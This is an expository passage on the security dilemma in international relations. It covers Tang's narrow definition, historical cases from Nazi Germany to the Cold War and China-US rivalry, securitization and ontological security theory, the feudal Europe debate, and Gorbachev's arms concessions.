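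A state's belief that a dispute has no peaceful solution can lead it to form malign intentions, which then make the belief true. In December 1978 Argentina's military government gave up hope of a settlement with Chile and ordered an invasion of the disputed islands, which it called off at the last moment when the Pope offered to mediate. By Tang's test, Argentina was then a predator towards Chile, and by 1984 it no longer was, although the islands in dispute were the same.

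The word "objectively" is also too strong. Whether two states could settle a dispute depends on the least that each would accept, which is a fact about their leaders' minds. At Munich, Chamberlain misjudged what Hitler would settle for, and a map of the Sudetenland could not have corrected that mistake.

### Structural in origin, but conditional

Tang argues that the security dilemma is structural in origin but not an inherent property of anarchy. It is structural because it cannot arise without anarchy and can trap two governments that have done nothing wrong. But it is also conditional, because anarchy is only one of its three essential conditions and does not determine whether states have malign intentions or how much power they accumulate.

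If Tang is right, the claim that anarchy *entails* the dilemma is false. That doesn't make anarchy safe, because an anarchy made up entirely of predatory states would also contain no security dilemmas in his sense. His view also leaves open how severe the dilemma must be between two peaceful states that do arm. They are in a dilemma by definition, but geography, history and their leaders' good sense may limit the harm to a minor expense.

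Rosato (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing from the record of 1871 to 1990 that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably causes them to compete for the means to security. Hitler and Stalin both ruled great powers in that period, and Tang excludes both, so the two scholars must mean different things by the term. They also disagree in substance, because Rosato rejects the view that great powers can escape the dilemma, or cooperate in spite of it, when conditions are right. But "almost invariably" describes what has usually happened, and a few exceptions are enough to show that anarchy does not make competition logically necessary.

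### Nazi Germany

Germany under Hitler is the easiest case to classify because historians have the captured records and know the outcome. Theorists disagree about why Hitler was so aggressive. Rendall (2022) observes that defensive realists often attribute reckless aggression to ideas or domestic politics, whereas offensive realists hold that expansion often makes states safer. Mearsheimer regards even the German and Japanese attempts to conquer their regions as gambles for security.

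Tang distinguishes motives from intentions, so his definition does not require settling whether Mearsheimer is right that Hitler mainly wanted Germany to be safe. Even if Hitler did want this, he meant to achieve it by destroying Poland and conquering much of the Soviet Union, so his neighbours had good reason to fear him. British and German rearmament reinforced each other, but Britain could not have ended the contest by proving it was harmless.

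### The early Cold War

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened steadily after 1944. Tang calls the period from about 1944 to 1948 a classic spiral, but says there was no security dilemma to cause it, because the Soviet Union under Stalin was a malign state.

Jervis had also denied that a security dilemma caused the Cold War, which surprised many of his admirers. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that he read Jervis's article three or four times to be sure this was its argument, then asked him what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not. Jervis traced the conflict to a clash of social systems and of ideological preferences for ordering the world, which made mutual security largely unattainable. But he thought the conflict also contained elements of a deep security dilemma.

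Under Tang's definition, a relationship cannot have even "elements" of a security dilemma if one party is malign. Jervis's looser usage seems more helpful here. Stalin could intend to dominate Eastern Europe and also fear American bombers, and an American measure aimed at his ambitions could increase that fear. Tang can answer that this is just an ordinary effect of deterring an aggressor. But a government deciding how many bombers to build still needs to know about that effect, and will miss it if it concludes that there is no dilemma and looks no further.

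### China and the United States

Military competition between China and the United States is much harder to classify because researchers don't have the secret records and both governments say they are defending the status quo.

Liff and Ikenberry (2014), in *Racing toward Tragedy?*, tried to distinguish competition caused by mistrust from competition caused by a real clash of interests. They examined Jervis's two variables and also asked whether clashing interests were driving the military build-ups, with at least one side wanting more than security. If both sides wanted only security, they asked whether each understood the other's motives. They applied this test to China's build-up and to the responses of Australia, Japan, Singapore, Vietnam and the United States.

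They found some competition that fitted a security dilemma. The region was not yet in a full-scale arms race, but they thought the competition could soon get much worse. In several cases, however, the main cause of competition was an identifiable conflict in which one side believed the other wanted to change the status quo.

China's maritime claims show how fear of a state's growing power can combine with a real conflict of interest. China claimed islands in the South and East China Seas decades before its military rise, which made it better able to enforce those claims. Its official defence spending nearly quintupled in nominal terms between 2002 and 2014, when it was more than double Japan's. This growth could alarm a neighbour even if China's intentions had not changed, which resembles a security dilemma. But the islands were already in dispute, and reassurance about motives would not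 settle who owned them.

Official doctrine gives little help. China's policy of "active defence" permits force only if China is attacked first, but Liff and Ikenberry point out that Chinese military writings may count almost any affront to the country's "sovereignty and territorial integrity" as an attack. A government can sincerely hold such a policy and regard itself as purely defensive, yet still alarm every country with which it has a border dispute.

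Tang's writing about China raises the same difficulty. *Revisiting China's Grand Strategy* (Tang, 2001) describes the core goal of Chinese security strategy as a peaceful and stable environment for economic reform. It also argues that China should have a pivotal position in regional security affairs and a political voice in global ones. These aims are compatible with benign intentions under Tang's later test, because a state can seek influence without threatening anybody. But an American official could read the same passage as a plan to push the United States out of Asia.

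Taiwan is the hardest part of the case. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory and has never renounced using force to take it, so it threatens the government in Taipei. Tang's definition, however, concerns what two states intend towards each other. China might not want to attack the United States but still be preparing to fight American forces if they came to Taiwan's aid. Whether that makes China malign towards the United States depends on whether the American commitment to Taiwan counts as part of American security, which the two governments dispute.

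The evidence suggests that the rivalry involves a real conflict over Taiwan and the regional order, as well as fears that go beyond that conflict, such as the fear that one's nuclear forces could not survive a first strike. A single label for the whole relationship would hide this mix. The choice of label also affects policy, since Glaser notes that the usual prescription for a greedy state includes economic and political measures to weaken it, which would frighten an insecure state.

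The region also has more than two armed states. Tang deliberately restricts his analysis to pairs because a third party makes the problem more complex. Seitz and Ji (2025), in *When Competition Becomes Contagious*, describe how arming within one pair can threaten the nuclear forces of a state outside it, which they call a type of security dilemma. For example, missiles that South Korea builds to destroy North Korean launchers may also be able to reach Chinese launchers. China then has a reason to build more, and the United States has a reason to respond, although neither began the exchange. The fear between Seoul and Beijing could be a misunderstanding even if North Korea's intentions are malign.

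### Tang against the wider definitions

Tang writes that Booth and Wheeler's account suffers from "serious misunderstandings". His basic objection is that they treat uncertainty about intentions, which is only one part of the security dilemma, as the dilemma itself. Since uncertainty never goes away, their definition makes the dilemma permanent and applies it to a government facing Hitler as well as one facing a frightened neighbour.

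Tang makes a similar complaint about Paul Roe, who studied ethnic conflict in the former Yugoslavia and divided security dilemmas into "tight", "regular" and "loose" ones. According to Tang, Roe's later work no longer includes the absence of malign intentions in the definition. Roe used Croatia as a case, but Tang regards its president, Franjo Tudjman, as an aggressor. Tang does not mean to excuse the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. He allows that Milošević's rhetoric and conduct may have made Tudjman aggressive, but he thinks that even then there was no security dilemma.

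This last example shows a weakness in the narrow definition. Tang accepts that a state can move from defensive to offensive strategies while its goals stay the same. So two peaceful states might begin in a security dilemma, frighten each other for years, and leave the dilemma when one decides to attack. Tang also holds that a genuine security dilemma generally does not lead states to war. If the decision to attack is itself a malign intention, this is partly true by definition. To test the claim fairly, a historian would have to ask what both sides intended several years before the fighting, and whether fear of each other had changed those intentions.

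### Does the dilemma rest on a mistake?

The American realist Randall Schweller criticized the concept on different grounds in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). He argued that if every state wants only security and knows that the others do too, none has anything to fear. If some states are known predators, the others are in danger but face no dilemma. The dilemma therefore arises only when peaceful states mistake one another for predators. Schweller concluded that aggressive states drive international conflict, and that the security dilemma would disappear if such states could not exist.

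This objection is especially serious for Tang because his definition excludes every case in which a state is actually aggressive. If the objection holds, every security dilemma he recognizes would be an error that better information can correct.

The best reply is that uncertainty can lead peaceful states to arm even when neither has made an error. As the earlier arithmetic showed, two such states can arm against each other even when each thinks the other is 95 per cent likely to be peaceful, and that estimate may be sound. Glaser (1997) makes the point more generally in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, where he describes the security dilemma as providing a rational foundation for the spiral model, which others had often explained by psychological bias.

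Schweller is still right that the security dilemma between two peaceful states depends on predators somewhere else, or at least on memories of them. Each state is afraid because a few states like its neighbour really are predators. If no government had ever attacked another, and none could imagine doing so, the same weapons and the same anarchy would frighten nobody. Predation is a fact about how states have behaved, and it does not follow from the absence of a world government.

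### What leaders can know

By Tang's definition, whether two states are in a security dilemma depends on what both of them really intend, which neither government can observe. Accepting this definition would not have helped a British minister decide what to do in April 1935. Tang acknowledges that it is hard to know what a leader really thinks at the time, but calls this "a totally different issue" from whether a dilemma exists.

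Tang is right that whether a state is in a security dilemma is a separate question from what its government believes. The two definitions are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. Booth and Wheeler describe a government's problem in working out what situation it faces, and Tang describes one of the situations it might be in. A minister who thinks there is an even chance that a neighbouring state is a predator thinks there is at most an even chance of being in a dilemma of Tang's kind. Booth and Wheeler's definition is useful for studying how governments make decisions, and Tang's is useful for studying what caused a war.

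Tang suggests that a state can find out what another state intends by watching how it treats other countries, or by signaling its own good intentions and seeing how the other state reacts. The second method differs from Kydd's theory, which explains what a state learns from receiving a concession rather than from making one.

Suppose the north thinks the south is as likely to be peaceful as not, and pulls two brigades back from the border. It expects a peaceful south to do the same eight times in ten, and a predatory south four times in ten, because a predator gains from looking friendly. If the south pulls back too, the north should raise its estimate that the south is peaceful from 50 to 67 per cent. If the south does nothing, the estimate should fall to 25 per cent. A government can therefore learn more from a bad response to a modest gesture than from a good one. Watching how a state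 treats others can also mislead, since many predators choose their victims carefully, as when Hitler signed a non-aggression pact with Poland in 1934.

### The case for a broader concept

Mitchell (2019), in *The Cycle of Insecurity*, argues that disputes over definitions and single causes have obscured the main insight, that all conflict involves a relational dynamic. He describes three dimensions of this dynamic: an environment of structural uncertainty, collective identities that depend on each other, and self-sustaining escalation. He applies the scheme to Northern Ireland.

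Northern Ireland would fit Tang's definition poorly. He accepts that anarchy can exist inside a country when central authority has collapsed, but the British state never collapsed there, although many people in both communities did not trust it to protect them. Unionists and nationalists also had a real disagreement over which country they should live in, and armed groups on both sides set out to kill. Yet fear in one community clearly increased fear in the other, and mediators could never have started work if they had first needed to establish that nobody had malign intentions.

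However, if the definition is so broad that the cycle is present in all conflict, it cannot help anyone distinguish the conflicts that reassurance could end from those it would prolong. Van Rythoven (2020), in *The Securitization Dilemma*, extends the idea in another direction, redefining the dilemma as a "logic of self-limitation" made up of choice, uncertainty and tragedy. Such redefinitions can reveal real similarities between situations, but they no longer describe what realists call inevitable, so they cannot show whether the realists are right.

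### Has the state system evolved?

Tang later extended the argument historically in *Social evolution of international politics* (2010). He contends that offensive and defensive realism are each correct about a different epoch, because the system has evolved from an offensive realist world into a defensive realist one. In his account, the system itself produced this change. He argues that conquest eliminated weak states and left fewer, larger ones that were harder to conquer, and that leaders gradually learned that aggression was rarely worthwhile.

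Tang (2013), in *The Social Evolution of International Politics*, dates the transformation to between 1648 and 1945 and argues that some regions have since become even more peaceful and rule-based. Tang also argues that the violent world before the transformation grew out of an early age that was close to paradise. If people once lived in separate groups with no authority above them and little fear of one another, anarchy does not necessarily produce the security dilemma. But the evidence about such remote times is thin, and empty land may have mattered more than peaceful habits, since a threatened group could move away.

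The later dates are easier to check, but the wars that Fiammenghi cites against Wendt's Lockean culture fall in the same three centuries, and the two world wars, the most destructive in history, came at the end of them. Tang can treat the world wars as the last and harshest lessons in the futility of conquest, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 suggests that not every government has learned them.

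Tang's history also implies that security dilemmas would be rare in a world of conquerors, since most states would have good reason to fear their neighbours. They would become common only once most states had given up conquest but could not yet be sure that the others had.

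## Critical theories on who defines threats and who gains from them

Tang and Wendt both treat a state as a single actor with its own intentions, while critical theorists of security look inside it. They agree with constructivists that people made the present system, but they also ask whose security a government means by "security", who has the authority to call something a threat, and who benefits when others believe it. These questions bear on premise 4, that a prudent state must assume the worst. If a few people decide what a state treats as a threat, and benefit from that decision, anarchy may explain less of the state's arming than the premise implies.

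### States and the people in them

Robert Cox, a Canadian political economist, gave critical theory its best-known slogan in *Social Forces, States and World Orders* (1981): "Theory is always for someone and for some purpose." He distinguished *problem-solving theory*, which takes existing institutions and power relations as given and is used to make them work more smoothly, from *critical theory*, which examines how they came about and whether they might be changing.

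For the northern and southern neighbours, a problem-solver might suggest a telephone line between the two general staffs or a limit on tanks near the border. A critical theorist would ask why the north treated unrest in a third country as a job for the army, and who made that decision. Cox granted that problem-solving theory is precise because it holds so much constant, but he objected that its users come to mistake the present order for a permanent one. Wendt's complaint about reification is similar. But knowing whom a theory serves does not show that it is false, so Jervis's two variables may be useful to defence ministries and still be right.

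Ken Booth argued in *Security and Emancipation* (1991) that people should come before states, because states are a means to people's safety and it is illogical to value the means above the end. He compared the state to a house, which needs upkeep, but not at the expense of its inhabitants. In his view, real security comes from emancipation, which means freeing people from war, poverty, oppression and other constraints on what they would choose to do.

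The Argentine military government that nearly invaded Chile in December 1978 was also abducting and killing its own citizens, almost 9,000 of them by a later official count and far more by some estimates. Booth would first ask whom the Argentine army was making safe, whereas the standard account focuses on whether Argentina and Chile misread each other. Bilgiç (2011), in *"Güvenlik İkilemi"ni Yeniden Düşünmek* ("Rethinking the Security Dilemma"), similarly complains that Cold War scholars reduced the state to a "black box". He recounts Brian Job's idea of an "insecurity dilemma", in which a government that cannot meet its people's needs loses legitimacy. The government and rival domestic groups then each try to protect themselves, which makes the country more dangerous for everyone.

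Putting people first also lowers the level of trust a state needs. In the earlier formula, a state with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −10 had to be 92 per cent confident of its rival before showing restraint. Suppose those figures leave out the harm that arming does to ordinary citizens through conscription and lost public services, and that this harm takes 2 off the payoff whenever the state arms. The two payoffs from arming then fall from 3 and 2 to 1 and 0, and the required confidence drops to 77 per cent. Booth's argument therefore weakens the case for arming but does not remove the dilemma. The required confidence is still high because even a government that cared only about its people would have to consider whether a neighbour might invade them.

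### How an issue becomes a threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of what scholars call the Copenhagen School, described how a society comes to regard something as a threat. Their term *securitization* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. In their definition, quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse*, it "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". The process has three steps:

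1. A speaker with some authority declares that the survival of something valuable, usually the nation, is at stake.
2. An audience whose support the speaker needs accepts the claim.
3. The speaker gains room for measures that the audience would normally resist, such as secrecy, conscription or emergency spending.

On 12 March 1947 President Truman told Congress that communist pressure on Greece and Turkey endangered American security, and asked for $400 million in aid. The Republicans who controlled Congress had promised to cut spending, but they approved the money within about two months. If they had refused, Truman's speech would still have been what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move, but it would not have achieved securitization.

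Wæver deliberately left the question of whether the threat is real out of the model. He cared more about how the language of security affects politics, particularly by dividing the world into "us" and "them". Hobson and Corry (2023) explain in *Existential security* that he was criticizing scholars who wanted to extend the word to poverty or the environment without considering this effect. The model is therefore useful for tracing how a fear spreads, but of little use for judging whether a government should share it. For example, Winston Churchill's warnings about German rearmament in the 1930s count as securitizing moves under the model, but it cannot show that they were correct.

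It also favours people whom others already listen to. Lene Hansen (2000), in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma*, gave the example of women in Pakistan at risk of "honour" killing, who could put themselves in greater danger by speaking out. Even speakers who persuade their audience may not become more secure. The European Union convinced its audience that access to semiconductors was a matter of survival, according to Farrand in *Promising security, delivering dependency*, but factories take years to build.

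### Why the nuclear threat to humanity did not take hold

Buzan and Wæver later used *macrosecuritization* for the same process on a larger scale, where the thing at risk may be humanity. Advocates have often tried this with nuclear weapons and climate change, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) conclude in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that none of these attempts has succeeded so far.

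The best chance to bring atomic weapons under international control came in June 1946, when the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it faced a choice between "the quick and the dead" and proposed an international authority over atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the talks failed.

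Matthew Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, asks why such efforts failed and why nuclear weapons remain. In a summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he explains that people initially disagreed about how grave the danger was. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the threat, societies had organized themselves around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. Scholars of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows enough about its dangers.

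Rendall's other explanation is that people widely believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, it is about 4 per cent over a four-year term, which a president may be willing to risk, but 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the problem to the next. Surveys suggest that the public reasons in a similar way. Many Americans and Russians have thought that nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, because it seemed distant and beyond their control, and they did not demand exceptional measures.

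Anarchy contributed to this failure, since neither Washington nor Moscow would disarm first. But the temptation to postpone does not depend on anarchy, since a world government whose leaders served short terms could also leave a small yearly risk to their successors. Rendall thinks the same may happen with AI if the danger in any one period looks small. He doubts that developers would make a superintelligent system safe all at once, or that it would necessarily stay safe, though many people expect the danger to pass once they have made it safe.

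National and human security can also compete directly. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, treats them as rival claims about nuclear weapons. A government that relies on deterrence sees these weapons as protecting the nation, while someone speaking for humanity sees them as the threat.

Speaking for humanity is not necessarily safer. Hobson and Corry warn that someone still has to decide who counts as humanity and what its protection requires, and that the result may be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be remote. If governments are allowed to take emergency measures against every remote risk to the species, the emergency never ends. A powerful state that claimed such powers would frighten other states, which could reasonably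 suspect it of protecting itself rather than humanity.

### Attachment to a rival

Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, suggests why a rivalry may continue even when neither side has a material reason for it. She argues that states want *ontological security*, a stable sense of who they are, as well as physical safety. People cannot plan or act without some idea of what to expect, so they settle into routines with those who matter most to them and grow attached to these routines, even harmful ones. In her example, an aspiring actor who waits tables may cling to being a waiter after ten years of failed auditions, because his daily work supports that identity.

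Mitzen applies this to two states that want only safety but arm because they cannot read each other's intentions. After many rounds they still cannot, but each knows how the other will behave, their generals have plans for the contest, and their diplomats know what to say. Each state began competing because it felt it had to, but in time competing becomes part of its identity, and it is always ready to fight even though it wants no particular territory. Because "only through conflict do they know who they are", as Mitzen puts it, a peace offer looks like a threat to a familiar way of life.

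Such states no longer prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming, a preference that players hold even in the prisoner's dilemma. More information about the rival would not help them, because a lack of information no longer causes their conflict. Mitzen argues that certainty sustains the conflict after uncertainty has started it, which reverses the usual explanation.

Mitzen's argument partly weakens and partly supports the claim that the security dilemma is inevitable. If Mitzen is right, an entrenched rivalry results from how two states have treated each other, and different conduct could have prevented it. But the rivalry is also harder to leave than defensive realists suppose. They expect peaceful states to learn their way out through costly signals, while Mitzen expects a state rigidly attached to its routines to be unable to absorb them.

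Mitzen blames this for the failure of the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians in the 1990s. Its designers relied on small steps to build confidence, assuming that both sides could learn from them. Israel used loopholes to build settlements, the Palestinians did too little to curb terrorism, and each side's conduct looked to the other like greed. Mitzen recommends replacing old routines with new ones, such as regular public meetings at which governments must justify their actions against shared aims. She also considers truth commissions and joint panels of historians useful because they help former enemies examine their habits with detachment.

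Mitzen acknowledges that states have no psyche, but replies that they have no body either, and realists still assume that they fear death. East Germany "died" in 1990 without the death of a single citizen. She adds that citizens draw part of their own sense of self from their country's distinctness. She also says the theory would explain why leaders as different as Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and Presidents Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan all met Soviet moves with similar distrust.

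That pattern has other explanations. For example, Soviet conduct may have given all four men similar grounds for distrust. Mitzen offers her cases as illustrations and leaves testing to later work. She predicts that states with rigid routines will not debate a rival's intentions or look for ways out. American officials argued about Soviet intentions throughout the Cold War, so it was only partly rigid by that standard. Research on ontological security has grown quickly since 2006, but Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, judged that it "seems to have reached an impasse".

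### Groups that profit from fear

Jack Snyder looked for the cause inside the state. Although he is a defensive realist, in *Myths of Empire* (1991) he examined who gains from an exaggerated threat, a question that critical theorists often raise but seldom answer in detail.

Arms and expansion usually bring large benefits to a few groups and a small loss to each person outside them. A shipyard owner therefore has a strong reason to campaign for battleships, while a taxpayer who loses a little on each one has hardly any reason to campaign against them. Groups with different aims can also trade support, which political scientists call *logrolling*. Suppose each of three groups wants a policy that gains it 6 but makes each of the other two groups lose 2 and the rest of the country lose 5. If the groups back one another, each gains 6 and loses 4, so each comes out ahead by 2. The rest of the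 country loses 15, so the country as a whole loses 9.

Snyder's leading case is Germany before 1914. The navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia, a major exporter. The army wanted a plan for a rapid attack in the west, which threatened France. The coalition gave each member what it wanted most and so antagonized all three powers at once, though hardly anyone had set out to do that.

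Backers of such a package promoted it with what Snyder called myths of empire, such as the claims that conquest benefits the country, that rivals will back down if threatened, or that one small loss will lead to many more. Later leaders may believe these myths, or voters may hold them to what they have said. Snyder thought established democracies were better at correcting such errors because the people who suffer from them have more say.

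The formula shows how a group's interests can distort its judgement even if it reports its preferences honestly. If a firm gains 2 whenever the state with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −10 arms, the firm's payoffs from arming are 5 and 4, instead of the state's 3 and 2. The firm then does better if the state arms, whatever the rival does, so no level of trust in the rival would make it prefer restraint. If the firm also controls what the government hears, its warnings carry little information, because it would give them whether or not the rival was a threat. Critics now make the same argument about AI companies that warn about China when they lobby.

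American estimates of Soviet missiles fit this pattern. In June 1961 US Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 120 or more launchers ready to fire intercontinental missiles. The Air Force would operate most of the missiles the United States built in reply. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, thought the Soviets had only a few launchers. Satellite photographs soon showed that the low estimates were much closer to the true number.

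But groups can also profit from real threats. American shipbuilders profited from the war against Japan, which had attacked Pearl Harbor. Copeland explains German policy in 1914 mainly by fear of Russia's growing power, which would have worried any German government. Snyder needs some idea of how dangerous the world really was to say that a coalition exaggerated, and this separates him from critical theorists who doubt that anyone can measure a threat neutrally.

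Snyder and Mitzen also disagree about what would end a rivalry. In Snyder's account, a new ruling coalition may be enough, whereas Mitzen's suggests that the new coalition will probably slip into the old routines because the rival still expects them. She accepts that both processes can operate at once, in which case reformers would have to defeat a domestic lobby and also change the relationship with the rival.

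### Mearsheimer's objection and Wendt's reply

In the winter of 1994–95 Mearsheimer attacked critical theory, a label he also applied to Wendt's work. He argued that if ideas shape how states behave, critical theorists should be able to explain why some ideas become dominant and others fade, and that they could not. When they tried, he said, they pointed to material changes, which suggested that ideas merely reflect those changes. He added that people who abandoned realism might take up something worse, such as fascism.

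Wendt replied to Mearsheimer in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that critical theory is a family of theories that includes Marxists, feminists and constructivists like himself. He shared Mearsheimer's assumptions that the international system is anarchic, that states are uncertain about one another's intentions and that they wish to survive. He described the security dilemma as a social structure in which states distrust one another so much that they assume the worst. Such structures combine shared knowledge, material resources and practices, so a constructivist can cite material causes without contradiction. He also denied that his approach predicts peace.

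This answers the charge of inconsistency better than the demand for an explanation. Wendt's loop of action and response implies that ideas fade when conduct stops confirming them, but it does not identify who will act differently first, or when. Snyder's coalitions partly explain this, because they give particular people a reason to promote or abandon an idea. Mearsheimer has a similar difficulty. Anarchy is constant, so it cannot explain why a relationship changes, and he must rely on shifts in power, which do not always coincide with the change.

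### Power politics in feudal Europe

Mearsheimer also appealed to history, arguing that if different ideas can produce a different kind of politics, some past age should show it. Critical theorists had pointed to the Middle Ages. John Ruggie had argued that medieval Europe differed in kind from the modern system because its authorities overlapped. A knight might owe service to two lords, and a bishop might answer to both a king and the pope.

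Markus Fischer, in *Feudal Europe, 800–1300* (1992), set out to test a claim he attributed to critical theorists, that a shared language of values brings matching practices. Medieval writers described a single Christian community in which those who prayed, fought and worked each served the others. But Fischer, drawing on historians such as Georges Duby, who had studied the Mâcon region of France, argued that lords behaved much like modern states. They fought for exclusive control of territory, used the bond between lord and vassal as a kind of alliance, preyed on the clergy and forced peasants into serfdom. Mearsheimer cited the study as evidence that power politics had prevailed even then.

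Hall and Kratochwil (1993), in *Medieval tales*, accused Fischer of a "tendentious reading" of other theorists, of misusing history, and of citing some references that did not support his claims. They cited the historian Susan Reynolds, who suspected that scholars had painted France too darkly because many of the records come from great churches, which had reason to complain about violent lords. They also discussed the First Crusade, when warriors such as the Norman knight Tancred answered a pope's appeal and left for a distant war, a choice that territorial rivalry at home does not easily explain.

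Their more theoretical point concerned *constitutive rules*, which create an activity instead of merely regulating it. The rules of chess make checkmate possible, whereas a speed limit only restrains people who could drive anyway. Feudal rules likewise defined what a vassal or an abbot was. A lord who forced his own candidate on an abbey broke a rule, but he still wanted an abbot, an office that made sense only within the Christian order he was abusing.

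Fischer (1993) replied to his critics in *On context, facts, and norms* and defended his references. His editor had asked him to cut 275 footnotes to about 75, so he had combined many of them. His critics had told him to read one historian more fully, and he noted that, one page further on, this historian wrote that lords "widely flouted" the church's right to choose its own abbots. He also objected that Reynolds had offered only "one reason for suspecting" a bias, which his critics had turned into a firm conclusion.

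Fischer is right that a shared ideal of community does not by itself make people behave like a community. The lords of Mâcon are a problem for anyone who expects a change of language to end power politics. Wendt could accept Fischer's point, since he holds that people may follow a norm only when someone forces them to. Hall and Kratochwil are right that broken rules can still shape what people fight over. How violent the period was remains uncertain, because the churches kept so many of the records.

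The violence may also have had a cause other than anarchy. Benno Teschke, in *Geopolitical Relations in the European Middle Ages* (1998), accepts that feudal lords lived in constant military rivalry but attributes it to how they made their living. They lived off what they took from peasants, so the surest way to grow richer was to seize more land and people to work it. A lord therefore had a reason to attack even a neighbour he did not fear. On this account, a change in who owned land and how they profited from it could have removed the main motive for war, even without a king or emperor strong enough to keep the peace.

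## Evidence from the end of the Cold War and from peace in Western Europe

The end of the Cold War and the long peace in Western Europe are the best evidence that states can leave a security dilemma once it has formed, which is a separate question from whether they could have avoided it. The United States and the Soviet Union ended a forty-year confrontation without fighting each other, and France and Germany, which had fought three wars in seventy years, stopped preparing for a fourth. Realists can explain both outcomes without giving up their view of anarchy, and Russia's return to hostility suggests that the escape from the Cold War was partly temporary.

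### Wendt's three routes out of self-help

In his 1992 article, Wendt started from the worst case, a war of all against all, and described three ways states might escape it without a world government.

Under mutual recognition of sovereignty, each state accepts the others' right to rule within their own borders. This takes little trust, because a state can recognize others on condition that they recognize it, as in a stag hunt. States that expect others to respect their borders can worry less about survival and spend less on arms. Wendt thought great powers might be the slowest to learn this, because small states cannot rely on their own strength and so discover sooner how much they depend on recognition. But recognition only turns enemies into rivals, who can still go to war, as they did in 1914.

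Another route is the gradual evolution of cooperation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the winner was "tit for tat", a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod's players cooperate out of self-interest, and their interests stay the same throughout. Wendt argued that real states may change as they cooperate, until they value the partnership itself. He admitted that this process is slow and works badly between states that already wish each other ill, which are the ones that need it most. Realists could therefore say that cooperation within the West depended on rivalry with the East.

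The last route is a deliberate effort by one state to change the relationship. Wendt divided it into four stages and used the "New Thinking" of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, as his example:

1. Agreement about the state's identity breaks down. By the 1980s many Soviet officials no longer believed Lenin's theory that capitalist and socialist states were bound to clash.
2. Leaders examine their old ideas and see how their own conduct has kept the conflict going.
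3. They act differently, and treat the rival as if it were already a partner, in the hope that it will grow into the part. Sociologists call this *altercasting*.
4. The rival rewards the new conduct, which encourages more of it.

If the rival does not reciprocate, it can exploit the state that moved first, and the new policy soon ends. Wendt also thought that leaders attempt such a change only when their old view of themselves no longer works and the losses from changing will not exceed the gains. In the Soviet case, he cited the country's failure to keep up with the West, its government's declining legitimacy, and Western reassurance that no one planned to invade. Economic weakness is therefore part of his explanation too.

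### What Gorbachev gave up

When Gorbachev took office in March 1985, the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of breaking the 1972 arms treaties, and its hard-liners treated even Soviet compliance as a cover for cheating. In November 1985 Gorbachev and Reagan met in Geneva and pledged that neither side would seek military superiority. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that the two sides needed equal security.

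Reagan and Gorbachev met again at Reykjavik in October 1986. They discussed abolishing most of their nuclear weapons but failed to agree because Reagan would not confine his missile-defence programme to the laboratory. Gorbachev had refused to sign any agreement on intermediate-range missiles without limits on that programme, but he dropped this condition in February 1987.

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker call the treaty a decisive step towards ending the Cold War.

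A year later, on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years, whatever the West did. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with the units trained for assault river crossings. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. That autumn the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and the Soviet army stayed in its barracks. In November 1990 a treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in Europe, which required much larger cuts in the East.

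### Four explanations

Booth and Wheeler attribute these moves to empathy, because Gorbachev began to understand how Soviet forces threatened the West and offered to remove the most threatening. Wendt sees a deliberate change of identity, and Kydd applies his theory of costly signals to Gorbachev's attempts at reassurance. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders little choice. The four accounts overlap, but each leads one to expect something different:

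| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| **Empathy** (Booth and Wheeler) | The cuts fall on the forces that the West feared most. |
| **Change of identity** (Wendt) | Soviet aims change as well as Soviet methods. |
| **Costly signals** (Kydd) | Western leaders discount speeches but respond to concessions that a predator would not make. |
| **Economic decline** (Brooks and Wohlforth) | Policy follows the economy, and even hard-liners support retreat. |

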